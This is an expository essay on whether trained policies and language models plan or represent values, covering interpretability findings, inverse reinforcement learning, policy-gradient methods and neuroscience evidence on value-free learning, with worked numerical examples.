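Each pass of a language model outputs only the next token, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a case where a pass also prepares a word that comes much later. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

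The interventions are stronger evidence than a probe alone would have been. Jenner and colleagues note that earlier work had decoded future words from a language model's activations without testing whether those words affected the current one. In the couplet, the planned word affected the words leading up to it. The presence of two candidates is also suggestive, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model had worked out a whole line for each. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers examined.

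Later tests found that models don't always plan this way. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues tried the same kind of poem on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. It improvised the rhyme instead of choosing it in advance. On programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in others, even when the tasks were similar.

Size seems to be part of the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, compares Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In simple sentences, the more capable models had a feature for a coming word, such as "accountant", that made them write "an" instead of "a" before it. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how far ahead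 the largest models plan within a pass.

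## What an action distribution reveals about value

If each of Leela's move preferences reflects how the resulting line turns out, as Cruz's experiments suggest, a preference functions partly as an action value. Asking whether a policy's probabilities are value estimates in another form combines three questions with different answers: whether an observer can calculate the values from the probabilities alone, whether the network represents values in its activations, and whether its choices depend on them. For example, a network with a separate value output must represent values somewhere, but its policy output may not depend on them.

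### When log probabilities measure value

The most favourable case is a policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In each state the policy visits, the bonus is a temperature λ times the policy's *entropy*, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work through the mathematics of this case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

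Let Q(s, a) be the *soft action value*, meaning the expected reward for the action plus everything that follows, including later bonuses. In state s, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) to be the same number for every action. That number is the soft state value V(s), so

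λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) must equal λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ). The policy is therefore a softmax of the soft action values, and multiplying an action's log probability by the temperature λ gives its soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

In the two-state problem at temperature 1, the soft value of T is log(e⁵ + e⁰), or 5.007. Going right from S is worth 0.9 × 5.007 = 4.506 and going left is worth 2. The gap is 2.506, so the policy goes right about 92.5% of the time. An observer who knows the temperature can recover the gap by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

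The observer cannot recover the values themselves from the action distribution. Adding 100 to both payoffs in S raises its soft value from 4.58 to 104.58 but leaves the distribution unchanged. If the temperature is also unknown, the observer can recover the gap between the payoffs only as a multiple of the temperature.

Soft values also differ from ordinary expected rewards. At a temperature of 5, the policy goes right about 69% of the time, which corresponds to a soft gap of 3.91. It then goes up from T 73% of the time, so going right earns only 1.29 more reward on average than going left. The rest of the gap is the bonus for the random choice in T.

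*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this policy from a *Boltzmann-rational* one, which applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal advantages and ignores later bonuses. At a temperature of 5, the Boltzmann-rational policy would go right only 62% of the time. The observer therefore needs to know which rule produced the probabilities before converting them into values.

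### Training that breaks the identity

Most policies discussed so far did not learn by maximising reward plus entropy. An imitator learns how often its expert chooses each action. If 70% of strong players choose one opening move and 30% another, the log ratio is 0.85, even if the moves are equally good. If the expert always picks the slightly better of two moves, the imitator learns to give that move a probability near 1. When the imitator can't predict the expert's choice, its probabilities also reflect its own uncertainty. The identity holds for an imitator only if the expert chose by the softmax rule.

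Without an entropy bonus, policy-gradient training never settles on a fixed gap between preferences. In state T, with small steps, the gap eventually grows with the logarithm of training time, so ten times as much training adds about 2.3. Multiplying the reward for "up" by ten also adds about 2.3, so a larger gap could mean a larger reward or just longer training. An entropy bonus at temperature 1 would make the gap settle at 5.

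AlphaZero's policy learns from visit counts, which mix the search's values with the network's prior. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* gives the distribution that the visit shares approximate:

share(a) = λ_N · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

Here P is the prior, Q is the value the search found and α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The weight λ_N is c√N / (N + number of actions), which shrinks as the number of simulations N grows. Like a softmax, the formula favours high values, but it is a different function, so taking logarithms does not recover the values.

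To see how much the prior matters, take the rescaled two-state problem, where "left" is worth 0.4 and "right" 0.9, and suppose the search has already found those values. With c at 1.25, the formula gives these shares for "right":

| Prior for "right" | 50 simulations | 800 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 71% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 99% |

The values are the same in every cell. An observer who knew the prior, c and N could reverse the formula to recover the 0.5 difference between the two values, but a network trained on the shares outputs only an estimate of those shares. The next search uses that output as its prior, so even with constant values, "right" gets a larger share in each round of training. If the two values were equal, the shares would reproduce the prior.

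### Comparing states and inferring rewards

Suppose the softmax identity does hold and the observer knows the temperature. The probabilities still don't show which states are good ones to be in, because a policy's values depend on the transitions and the rewards as well. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, write the calculation as

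Vπ = (I − γPπ)⁻¹ rπ

where Pπ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, rπ holds the expected immediate rewards, and I is the identity matrix. For the temperature-1 policy in the two-state problem, this gives ordinary values of 4.97 for T and 4.28 for S. Different rewards can give very different values for the same policy:

| Action | Original reward | Altered reward |
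| --- | --- | --- |
| Left from S | 2 | 2 |
| Right from S | 0 | 9 |
| Up from T | 5 | −5 |
| Down from T | 0 | −10 |

The altered rewards lower the soft value of T from 5.007 to −4.993. But going right still has a value of 9 + 0.9 × (−4.993) = 4.506, and the values of "up" and "down" still differ by 5. The policy is therefore unchanged in both states, although T now has a negative value.

This change is an example of *reward shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. In the example, Φ is 10 for T and zero elsewhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about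 the problem.

Cao and colleagues prove a stronger result for softmax policies. An observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy. The two-state problem, for example, has four unknown rewards, but the policy provides only two independent numbers, one probability in each state, so the values of S and T remain free.

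A policy that always takes the best action reveals even less. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer rewards from optimal behaviour. Any given policy is optimal under many reward functions, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, though this may not be the true reward.

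Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless when every reward consistent with the data leads to the same result in the observer's intended use. Either column of the table is good enough for choosing actions in the original problem. But if a blocked passage made "right" end the task before T, and each action kept its reward, the best choice would be "left" under the original rewards and "right" under the altered ones.

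Observing the same system under changed conditions can remove some of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the policy under two sufficiently different discount factors or sets of transitions determines the rewards up to a constant. If the discount in the two-state problem falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the policy goes right 62% of the time under the original rewards and 99% under the altered ones, which is enough to tell the columns apart. The value of S is still unknown, because no action leads back to S and its payoffs could all be 100 higher without changing the policy.

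All of these methods assume that the system pursues its rewards competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into a policy. The policy "S: right, T: up" then has several trivial explanations:

- A planner that ignores rewards and always produces this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere.
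- A planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for "right" in S and "up" in T and zero for the others.
- A planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for those two actions and zero for the others.

Preferring simpler explanations does not help to identify the reward behind a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. The trivial explanations are hardly longer than a description of the policy, while a realistic account of a person's biases and aims is likely to be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any explanation also gives an explanation of similar length for the same policy. These results depend on the programming language used to measure length, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they hold for any reasonable choice.

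Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rationality that can't come from behaviour alone. This is a serious obstacle with human beings, but engineers usually know a trained network's reward and learning algorithm, so they can often supply the missing assumption themselves. When they do, they are using the training records as well as the policy.

### Are a language model's logits action values?

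A language model also fits the definition of a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that its logits are always optimal soft action values for some reward function. Their argument runs the softmax identity in reverse. Take the logits as Q and calculate V from them. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the Bellman equation gives the token's reward by subtraction (leaving out a term for a reference model):

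r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

The construction works for any set of logits, including those of an untrained network with random weights, so it is not evidence that the model has learned to predict reward. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting reward function may be irregular. They also note that adding the same number to every logit in one state changes the action values and the rewards but not the policy.

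Their more substantial result concerns *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one answer to the other. The method compares the model with a fixed reference copy, usually from before this training. For each token, the quantity

β log (π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), where β is the temperature. Summed over an answer, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels when training compares them. A single comparison therefore provides information only about the totals, and the model has to work out from many comparisons which tokens mattered.

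The derivation assumes that people's preferences follow a standard formula based on the difference in total reward, and that nothing has value after the last token. It also assumes that each token leads to one known next state. This assumption fails in a conversation, where the next state depends on the user's reply.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that a 2.8-billion-parameter model had learned which tokens mattered. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The implied rewards singled out these errors and changed little elsewhere. This is promising, but the test was qualitative and used only a few examples.

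They also searched for answers with a high total log probability by keeping several partial answers (beams) at each step. On 256 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the reference 10–15% more often with five beams than with ordinary decoding. With more beams, the answers became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often. A more thorough search should not worsen results if the value estimate is accurate, so this decline suggests that the implied rewards contain errors that a search can exploit. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges the use of such implied rewards more directly by comparing them with models trained explicitly to judge answers.

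Training can also make logits estimate action values directly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to find paths through a graph. Q-learning adjusts the logits to approximate action values, while policy-gradient training adjusts them only to make rewarded paths more likely. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that earlier methods added separate value outputs with new weights because learning values is very different from predicting the next token. Those methods' designers evidently did not assume that the ordinary logits already estimated values.

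### What competent behaviour reveals about the world

A policy's choices can reveal the transitions even when they don't reveal the values. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a policy that takes a goal as input and does well on many multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues infer the transitions from the policy and the goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy and the transitions.

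One method is to give the policy a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot has to pull a lever 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: the lever jams at most k times, or it jams more than k times. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 40, the lever probably jams about 40% of the time. An observer can repeat this for every action and state without looking inside the robot.

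Let p be the true probability of a transition, n the largest number of subgoals the policy can handle in sequence, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible policy. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and n at 101, the error is at most about 0.075. The guarantee is weaker for rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be large compared with p. There is no such guarantee for policies that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

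In a test of a simplified version of the method on a random problem with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic and observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and reduces the number of goals the policy must handle. For policies that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise, a robot could qualify by tossing a coin to choose between the lever goals. It would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the lever.

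*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even an action policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, this means only that the model can be recovered from the policy's choices. They say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. Their result is still stronger than the construction for language-model logits because it recovers the real transitions. They point out that older theorems in decision theory can assign beliefs and preferences even to a purely random policy, which need not have learned anything.

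An observer who has recovered the transitions and knows the goal can calculate values, but the network itself may never do that calculation. The theorem also doesn't cover Leela or the other chess policies, because they have only one goal and nobody can ask them to choose between alternatives.

### Probing for values and the case of Leela

To test whether a network represents values, researchers can run the policy, record its activations and the rewards that follow, and train a probe on part of the data to predict the return from the activations. If the probe also predicts the return on the rest of the data, the activations contain enough information to estimate the value.

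A probe's success at predicting the score in Pong is limited evidence that the network computes a value. The side the ball is approaching is a good guide to who may score next, and any competent policy has to represent the ball's movement. The probe could predict the score from that movement even if the network never computed a value.

Researchers can make the test stricter by requiring the probe's estimates to satisfy the Bellman equation from one step to the next. They can also add noise to the policy and check whether the estimates fall as its play gets worse, or use the estimates to choose actions and compare the results with the policy's own. To show that the policy uses these estimates, they would still have to intervene on the activations.

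A policy also doesn't need to represent the value of the current state, because adding the same amount to every action's preference leaves the action distribution unchanged. A probe for the differences in value between actions would therefore be more informative than one for the state value. So far, the most value-like quantities found inside a policy network are the route activations in Sokoban networks, although they don't fall with each extra step as discounted values should.

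Leela offers a different kind of test because its network has a policy output, trained on visit shares, and a value output, trained on game results. The two outputs share the same layers, so the activations in those layers must contain information about the value of the current position.

The policy and value outputs can nevertheless disagree about a move. In the forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final policy chooses another. Sandmann and colleagues compared the value output after each of these two moves, and it gave the player a higher chance of winning after the winning move in 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles. In those puzzles, applying the softmax identity to the policy would rank the winning move below the other, contradicting the network's own value estimates.

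Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles that the policy had failed, so the 97.0% is not a general rate of disagreement. They also got each move's value from a separate forward pass, by making the move on the board and running the network on the new position, which amounts to a one-step value lookup. The network may recognise a win more easily after the sacrifice than before it, so the result doesn't show that the original pass contained the correct values of both moves and the policy didn't use them. A direct test would alter, during the original pass, the activations that the value output depends on and measure whether the policy changes. Sandmann and colleagues instead steered chess concepts such as threats and king safety, so their experiments leave this question open.

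The training target does not explain the disagreement. In the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received most of the visits in the training search, and in 99.5% of these puzzles it also had the highest value. The policy's probabilities therefore match neither the search's values nor its visit shares. The complete engine still finds the winning moves if it searches long enough, because the prior's influence shrinks as the search continues.

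## Whether a policy can be learned without values

A trained policy can select an action without estimating its value, but the policy's training may still have relied on such estimates. Training methods differ in this, and cognitive scientists disagree about whether the simplest ones use values at all.

### Returns, baselines and critics

Policy-gradient training changes a network's weights in the direction that raises its expected return, J. The policy-gradient theorem gives that direction:

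∇J = E[Qπ(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

E is the average over the states and actions that the policy itself produces. ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more probable in state s, and the action value sets the size of that change. The learner doesn't know the action value, so each algorithm has to use a substitute.

REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, uses the *sampled return*, the discounted reward that the system received after taking the action. Suppose that in the two-state problem both actions are equally likely in each state and the step size is 0.1. If the system goes right and then up, its return from S is 4.5, and the preference for "right" rises by 0.1 × 4.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. If it goes left, its return is 2, and the preference for "right" falls by 0.1. Under this policy "right" is worth 2.25 on average, slightly more than the 2 for "left", so chance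 can easily hide the difference over a few attempts.

Two additions reduce this noise. A *baseline* is an amount subtracted from the return, usually an estimate of the state's value. A *critic* is a learned value function. It can supply the baseline, and its estimate can also replace the later rewards, so that the multiplier becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s). The table shows how one attempt changes the preference for "right", assuming the baseline and critic are exact.

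| What the system does | Chance | Sampled return | Return minus baseline | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, then up | 25% | +0.225 | +0.119 | +0.006 |
| Right, then down | 25% | 0 | −0.106 | +0.006 |
| Left | 50% | −0.100 | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| Average | | +0.006 | +0.006 | +0.006 |

All three methods move the policy in the same direction on average. The baseline cuts the standard deviation of the changes by about 40%, and the exact critic removes the variation altogether.

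An inaccurate critic can also push the policy in the wrong direction. If the critic still gave both states a value of zero, going right would leave the preference for "right" unchanged and going left would lower it by 0.1, so training would favour the worse action until the critic improved. An inaccurate baseline does not cause this problem. ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so subtracting a fixed amount from every return in a state does not change the average update.

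*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that two popular methods, TRPO and PPO, use value functions to stabilise learning. REINFORCE learns a policy without them, so they are useful but not necessary. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, an older paper by Baxter and Bartlett that went online in 2025, gives a reason to avoid value functions. Even when the errors in the values are small, the resulting policy may still be poor. With a discount of 0.99, for example, the standard bound allows a policy that acts on slightly wrong state values to lose up to 198 times the largest error.

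### What an imitator needs

When the expert takes action a\*, an imitator's update raises the preference for a\* by α(1 − π(a\*)) and lowers the preference for every other action b by απ(b). This is the REINFORCE update with the return replaced by 1, and it uses no reward, baseline or critic.

A policy can learn to imitate an expert without receiving any values, though the expert may have used values to choose its moves. Stockfish's value estimates determined which moves the ChessBench imitator copied, although the imitator never received them. Imitation learning would work just as well on the moves of an expert who played from habit.

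Selecting the training data can reintroduce reward. If engineers have a network play itself and then train it only on the winners' moves, each move's update is multiplied by 1 if its player won and 0 otherwise, which is REINFORCE with those numbers as the reward.

### Value-free models of behaviour

Cognitive scientists use these algorithms to model how animals and people learn to choose. Most such models assume that the learner estimates a value for each option and compares these values. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, argue that policy-gradient models explain recent behavioural and neural findings more simply. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) compared a REINFORCE-type learner with a value learner that had the same number of free parameters, and the REINFORCE-type learner fitted the behaviour of nine mice better.

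Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain does not by default make choices by rating each item's worth on a scale common to all goods. This worth corresponds to the reward R in reinforcement learning, not to the expected sum of rewards V. Many neurons fire more for better options, but attention and planned movements also vary with how good an option is, so the correlation doesn't show that the neurons encode worth.

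A policy can lose information about how good each action is. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor-critic learner, which trains a policy (the actor) using a critic's errors, may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The critic doesn't hold this information either, because it learns the value of the state, not of each action.

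Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015). People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the option that won less often and the one that lost less often, they tended to choose the one that lost less often. Suppose the four options were worth 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 points. A learner that compared values would choose 0.25 over −0.25, but a learner that formed preferences within each pair would choose −0.25, as people tended to. This result is evidence against values on one common scale, but weaker evidence against values in general, because a learner that stored advantages (each option's value minus its pair's average) would make the same choice.

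A more radical model removes reward from the update. In *Habits without values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) propose that habits grow stronger each time an animal takes an action, whatever follows. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* writes a habit rule of this kind as

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1 − H(s, a)) for the chosen action

H(s, b) ← H(s, b) + α(0 − H(s, b)) for the others

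This is close to the imitator's update, with the animal's own past behaviour as the expert. The rule cannot find good actions on its own, so a second, value-based system has to choose first. In a simulation in Miller, Ludvig and colleagues' *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, action A earned a reward half the time and B never did, and after 1,000 trials the reward probabilities swapped. The value-based system soon preferred B, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for a long time.

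*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reports signs of such a process in seven datasets covering 594 people. In most of them, participants learned which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people avoided the mistake they had made more often. They did when there were few pictures, but in four of the five datasets that included six pictures, this avoidance disappeared at six, although people still learned the right keys.

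The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process. Working memory uses feedback but holds little, while the slow process strengthened a response as much after "incorrect" as after "correct". In simulations, the slow process could not learn a good policy alone, and working memory could do so only when there was very little to remember. Together they could learn one, because working memory led to enough correct key presses for the slow process to copy. Collins notes that a process which learns from reward might contribute more in other tasks.

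### Is a sampled return already a value?

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that replacing a value-based model with a policy-gradient one doesn't get rid of value. They accept that such a learner can act without values but argue that it needs them to learn. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To improve its policy, the learner has to measure how successful each action was.
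2. By the policy-gradient theorem, the right measure is the action value. Immediate reward won't do in general.
3. The sampled return in REINFORCE is an estimate of the action value.
4. The learner therefore represents action values while it learns, even though it discards them after each episode.

The second premise is correct. In the two-state problem, a learner that used immediate reward would learn to go left. Fox and Loewenstein point out that this problem doesn't appear in many experiments, because each choice leads only to one immediate reward. In such tasks, including the one Collins used, expected reward and action value are equal.

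The third premise is also statistically correct. The returns for "right" are 4.5 and 0, which average 2.25, its action value, so a single return is an unbiased estimate of that value. A single die roll is also an unbiased estimate of the average roll, 3.5, but someone who writes down a 6 has not represented that average. The return records what happened on one occasion. It arrives too late to guide the action that produced it, and it gives no prediction for the next visit. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) therefore does not contradict the third premise when it states that REINFORCE never constructs a value function.

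Some policy-gradient methods don't compute the return. They keep an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades by the discount factor at each step, and multiply each reward by the trace as it arrives. Going right adds 0.5 to the trace for "right". One step later the trace has faded to 0.45, and the reward of 5 raises the preference by 0.1 × 5 × 0.45 = 0.225. REINFORCE made the same change, but this method never computes the return of 4.5. Fox and Loewenstein mention these methods in a footnote. They say that a mathematical transformation can still recover value from them, but set them aside because models of behaviour rarely use them. However, how often researchers use a method doesn't affect whether learning requires values, and a learner doesn't necessarily represent a quantity just because an observer could calculate it. The fourth step therefore doesn't hold for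 policy-gradient methods in general.

Fox and Loewenstein argue that value comes from the objective. A learner that maximises expected discounted reward is by definition maximising the value of its starting state, whichever algorithm it uses. This gives cognitive scientists good reason to question the objective itself, including its assumptions about discounting and risk, instead of only trying different algorithms. But the learner need not compute values for its actions. For example, a program could make a small random change to its weights, play a thousand games and keep the change if its total score rose. It would pursue the same objective without evaluating any individual move. Fox and Loewenstein also note that policy-gradient methods can work when the agent can score only a whole sequence of actions and that score can't be split into a sum over the individual actions. All these methods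 need some measure of how well things turned out, which is a weaker requirement than action values.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends a similar view against Hayden and Niv by separating the *decision phase* from the *learning phase*. A policy-gradient learner may not use values when it decides, but the total reward used to adjust its preferences combines food, safety and other goods on one scale. This argument concerns R, so it addresses Hayden and Niv's definition more directly than Fox and Loewenstein's argument does. Hayden and Niv agree that summing rewards presupposes a common scale, but not that the rewards must be as consistent as economists' values.

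### A dopamine signal for repetition

These replies do not apply to a learning rule that contains no reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report evidence that the mouse brain uses such a rule in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Dopamine is best known for signalling *reward prediction errors*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. An *action prediction error* is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. In the habit rule above, it is the term 1 − H(s, a).

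Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Correct choices earned a reward. Greenstreet and colleagues measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward. In the tail of the striatum it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it behaved as an action prediction error should:

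- It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning.
- It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial.
- It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound and the mouse made the same movement.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

To test whether the signal drives learning, they used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice increasingly chose the side paired with stimulation. The stimulation didn't affect the choice on the same trial, and it had no effect when it came at the time of the outcome. The mice also didn't seek out places where they received it, which suggests that it wasn't rewarding in itself.

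Mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and reached a lower level of accuracy. A computer model provides a possible explanation. With action prediction errors alone, the model kept choosing at random. This is expected of a learner that imitates itself, because the changes average zero over its own choices, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average policy update unchanged. With reward prediction errors alone, the model learned the task, and with both it learned faster. In mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training but had a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

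This is strong evidence for a value-free teaching signal, though not for value-free learning of the whole task. Greenstreet and colleagues note that the mice first took the repeated actions to get reward, so the stored habits indirectly reflect long-term value. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may also have other functions, since it responded to threats in the same animals. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) links action prediction errors to distillation. Its model trains a simple default policy to match the action probabilities of a more capable one, without using reward, much as a chess network learns from a search.

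### After the critic is gone

Once training ends, engineers can delete a PPO network's critic and the policy will make the same choices. Hayden and Niv's argument implies that the remaining preferences are not values, and the juice example shows how little preferences may reveal about values. Fox and Loewenstein count the algorithm that updates the policy network as part of the agent, so they would object to treating the network as the whole agent. But their argument is about learning, and it gives no reason to think that a network that has stopped learning still uses values. On Sripada's account, a common scale of reward shaped the network, but the network need not use that scale when it acts.

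The missing critic matters again if the rewards change and training resumes, because engineers then need new returns or a new critic. A critic trained from scratch can push the policy in the wrong direction at first.

A policy may still contain information about value after its critic is deleted. If the two shared layers, as Leela's policy and value outputs do, the policy still computes the shared activations. The training method alone also doesn't determine whether a policy contains information about value, because REINFORCE, PPO and imitation could in principle all arrive at the same weights. The networks would then be identical inside, although only the one trained with PPO had ever had a critic.

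## What choosing by learned preference would need to count as planning

After engineers remove its critic, a trained network chooses actions by its learned preferences alone, with no explicit value estimates. For convenience, we could call this way of choosing *planning-by-preference*, though the term is not established and a system that fits it might not be planning at all.

The word "preference" also has two meanings in this debate. An action preference is a number attached to an action, such as going right. Researchers who write planning software more often mean preferring one outcome to another, such as eating at home instead of in a restaurant. A system can have either kind of preference without the other.

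### Four definitions

Sutton and Barto call any computation "planning" if it uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. This includes search before a move, as well as value iteration and Dyna, which do much of their computation before the system has to act. It doesn't include running a finished policy, however good, because that doesn't produce or improve a policy.

Psychologists who study animal learning have a related idea, goal-directed action. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez (2018) argue that it requires a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes that outcome. Habits do not meet both requirements. Under the matching tests described in *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action is goal-directed if it changes both when its consequences change and when the value of those consequences changes.

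Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour rather than inner workings, and look for three signs: generalising to new situations, learning from little data, and doing better with more time to think. They doubt that a definition should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. Their recurrent Sokoban network showed all three signs. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. When tested on levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four, it lost only 3.5%, while an earlier agent that ran explicit simulations with a model had lost 34%. By this sign, the earlier agent looks less like a planner than the recurrent network, which ran no such simulations.

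Beren Millidge separates direct from amortised optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out its response when it meets a new situation, as tree search does. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to solutions, and uses reward only to train that mapping. A reader of the post illustrates the difference with language models. Generating many answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest is direct optimisation. Training the language model on the reward model's scores, so that a single answer is usually good, is amortised optimisation. Millidge thinks it would be hard for a powerful direct optimiser to form inside a network with a fixed-length pass. Another reader objects that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs.

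### Ranking outcomes without measuring them

Sutton and Barto add that every method of planning by searching through states computes a value function to improve the policy. This is a generalisation about methods, not part of their definition of planning. Planners that only rank outcomes are a good reason to keep the generalisation separate from the definition.

*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) uses the example of Claire, who is hungry and wants to end up fed and at home. She can cook, order a takeaway or go out. She most wants spaghetti, then pizza, then crêpes. She can also have preferences about the whole plan, such as never driving while it snows. The paper's planner, PPLAN, builds plans one action at a time and works first on the partial plans that could still turn out best. For instance, if Claire would like to stay at home throughout,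 a plan that begins with a trip to the shops can no longer satisfy that preference.

In the paper, each option has a number from 0 (ideal) to 1, with pizza at 0.4 and crêpes at 0.5. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that an ordered list of labels from "best" to "worst" would work as well. Numbers are needed only to add up how well a plan satisfies several preferences. Claire could instead rank her preferences by importance and use the lesser ones to break ties.

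A tree search can also work with only a ranking of outcomes. In the two-state problem, going right and then up gives the best result, going left gives an acceptable one, and going right and then down gives the worst. A program that works backwards from that ranking picks "up" in T and "right" in S without calculating 4.5. A chess search that follows every line to the end of the game needs only the ranking of a win above a draw and a draw above a loss.

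Replacing the labels with 3, 2 and 1 would not show that they are values, because 1,000, 2 and 1 would lead to the same choices. The sizes of the numbers therefore carry no information.

When outcomes depend on chance, the best choice can depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose "up" worked only half the time and otherwise earned nothing. Going right would then give an even chance of the best and the worst result, while going left would still guarantee the acceptable one. With the original rewards, "right" is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 on average and remains the better choice. If "up" paid 3 instead of 5, "right" would be worth only 1.35, and "left" would be better. The order of the three results is the same in both cases, so a method that knows only the order cannot get both right.

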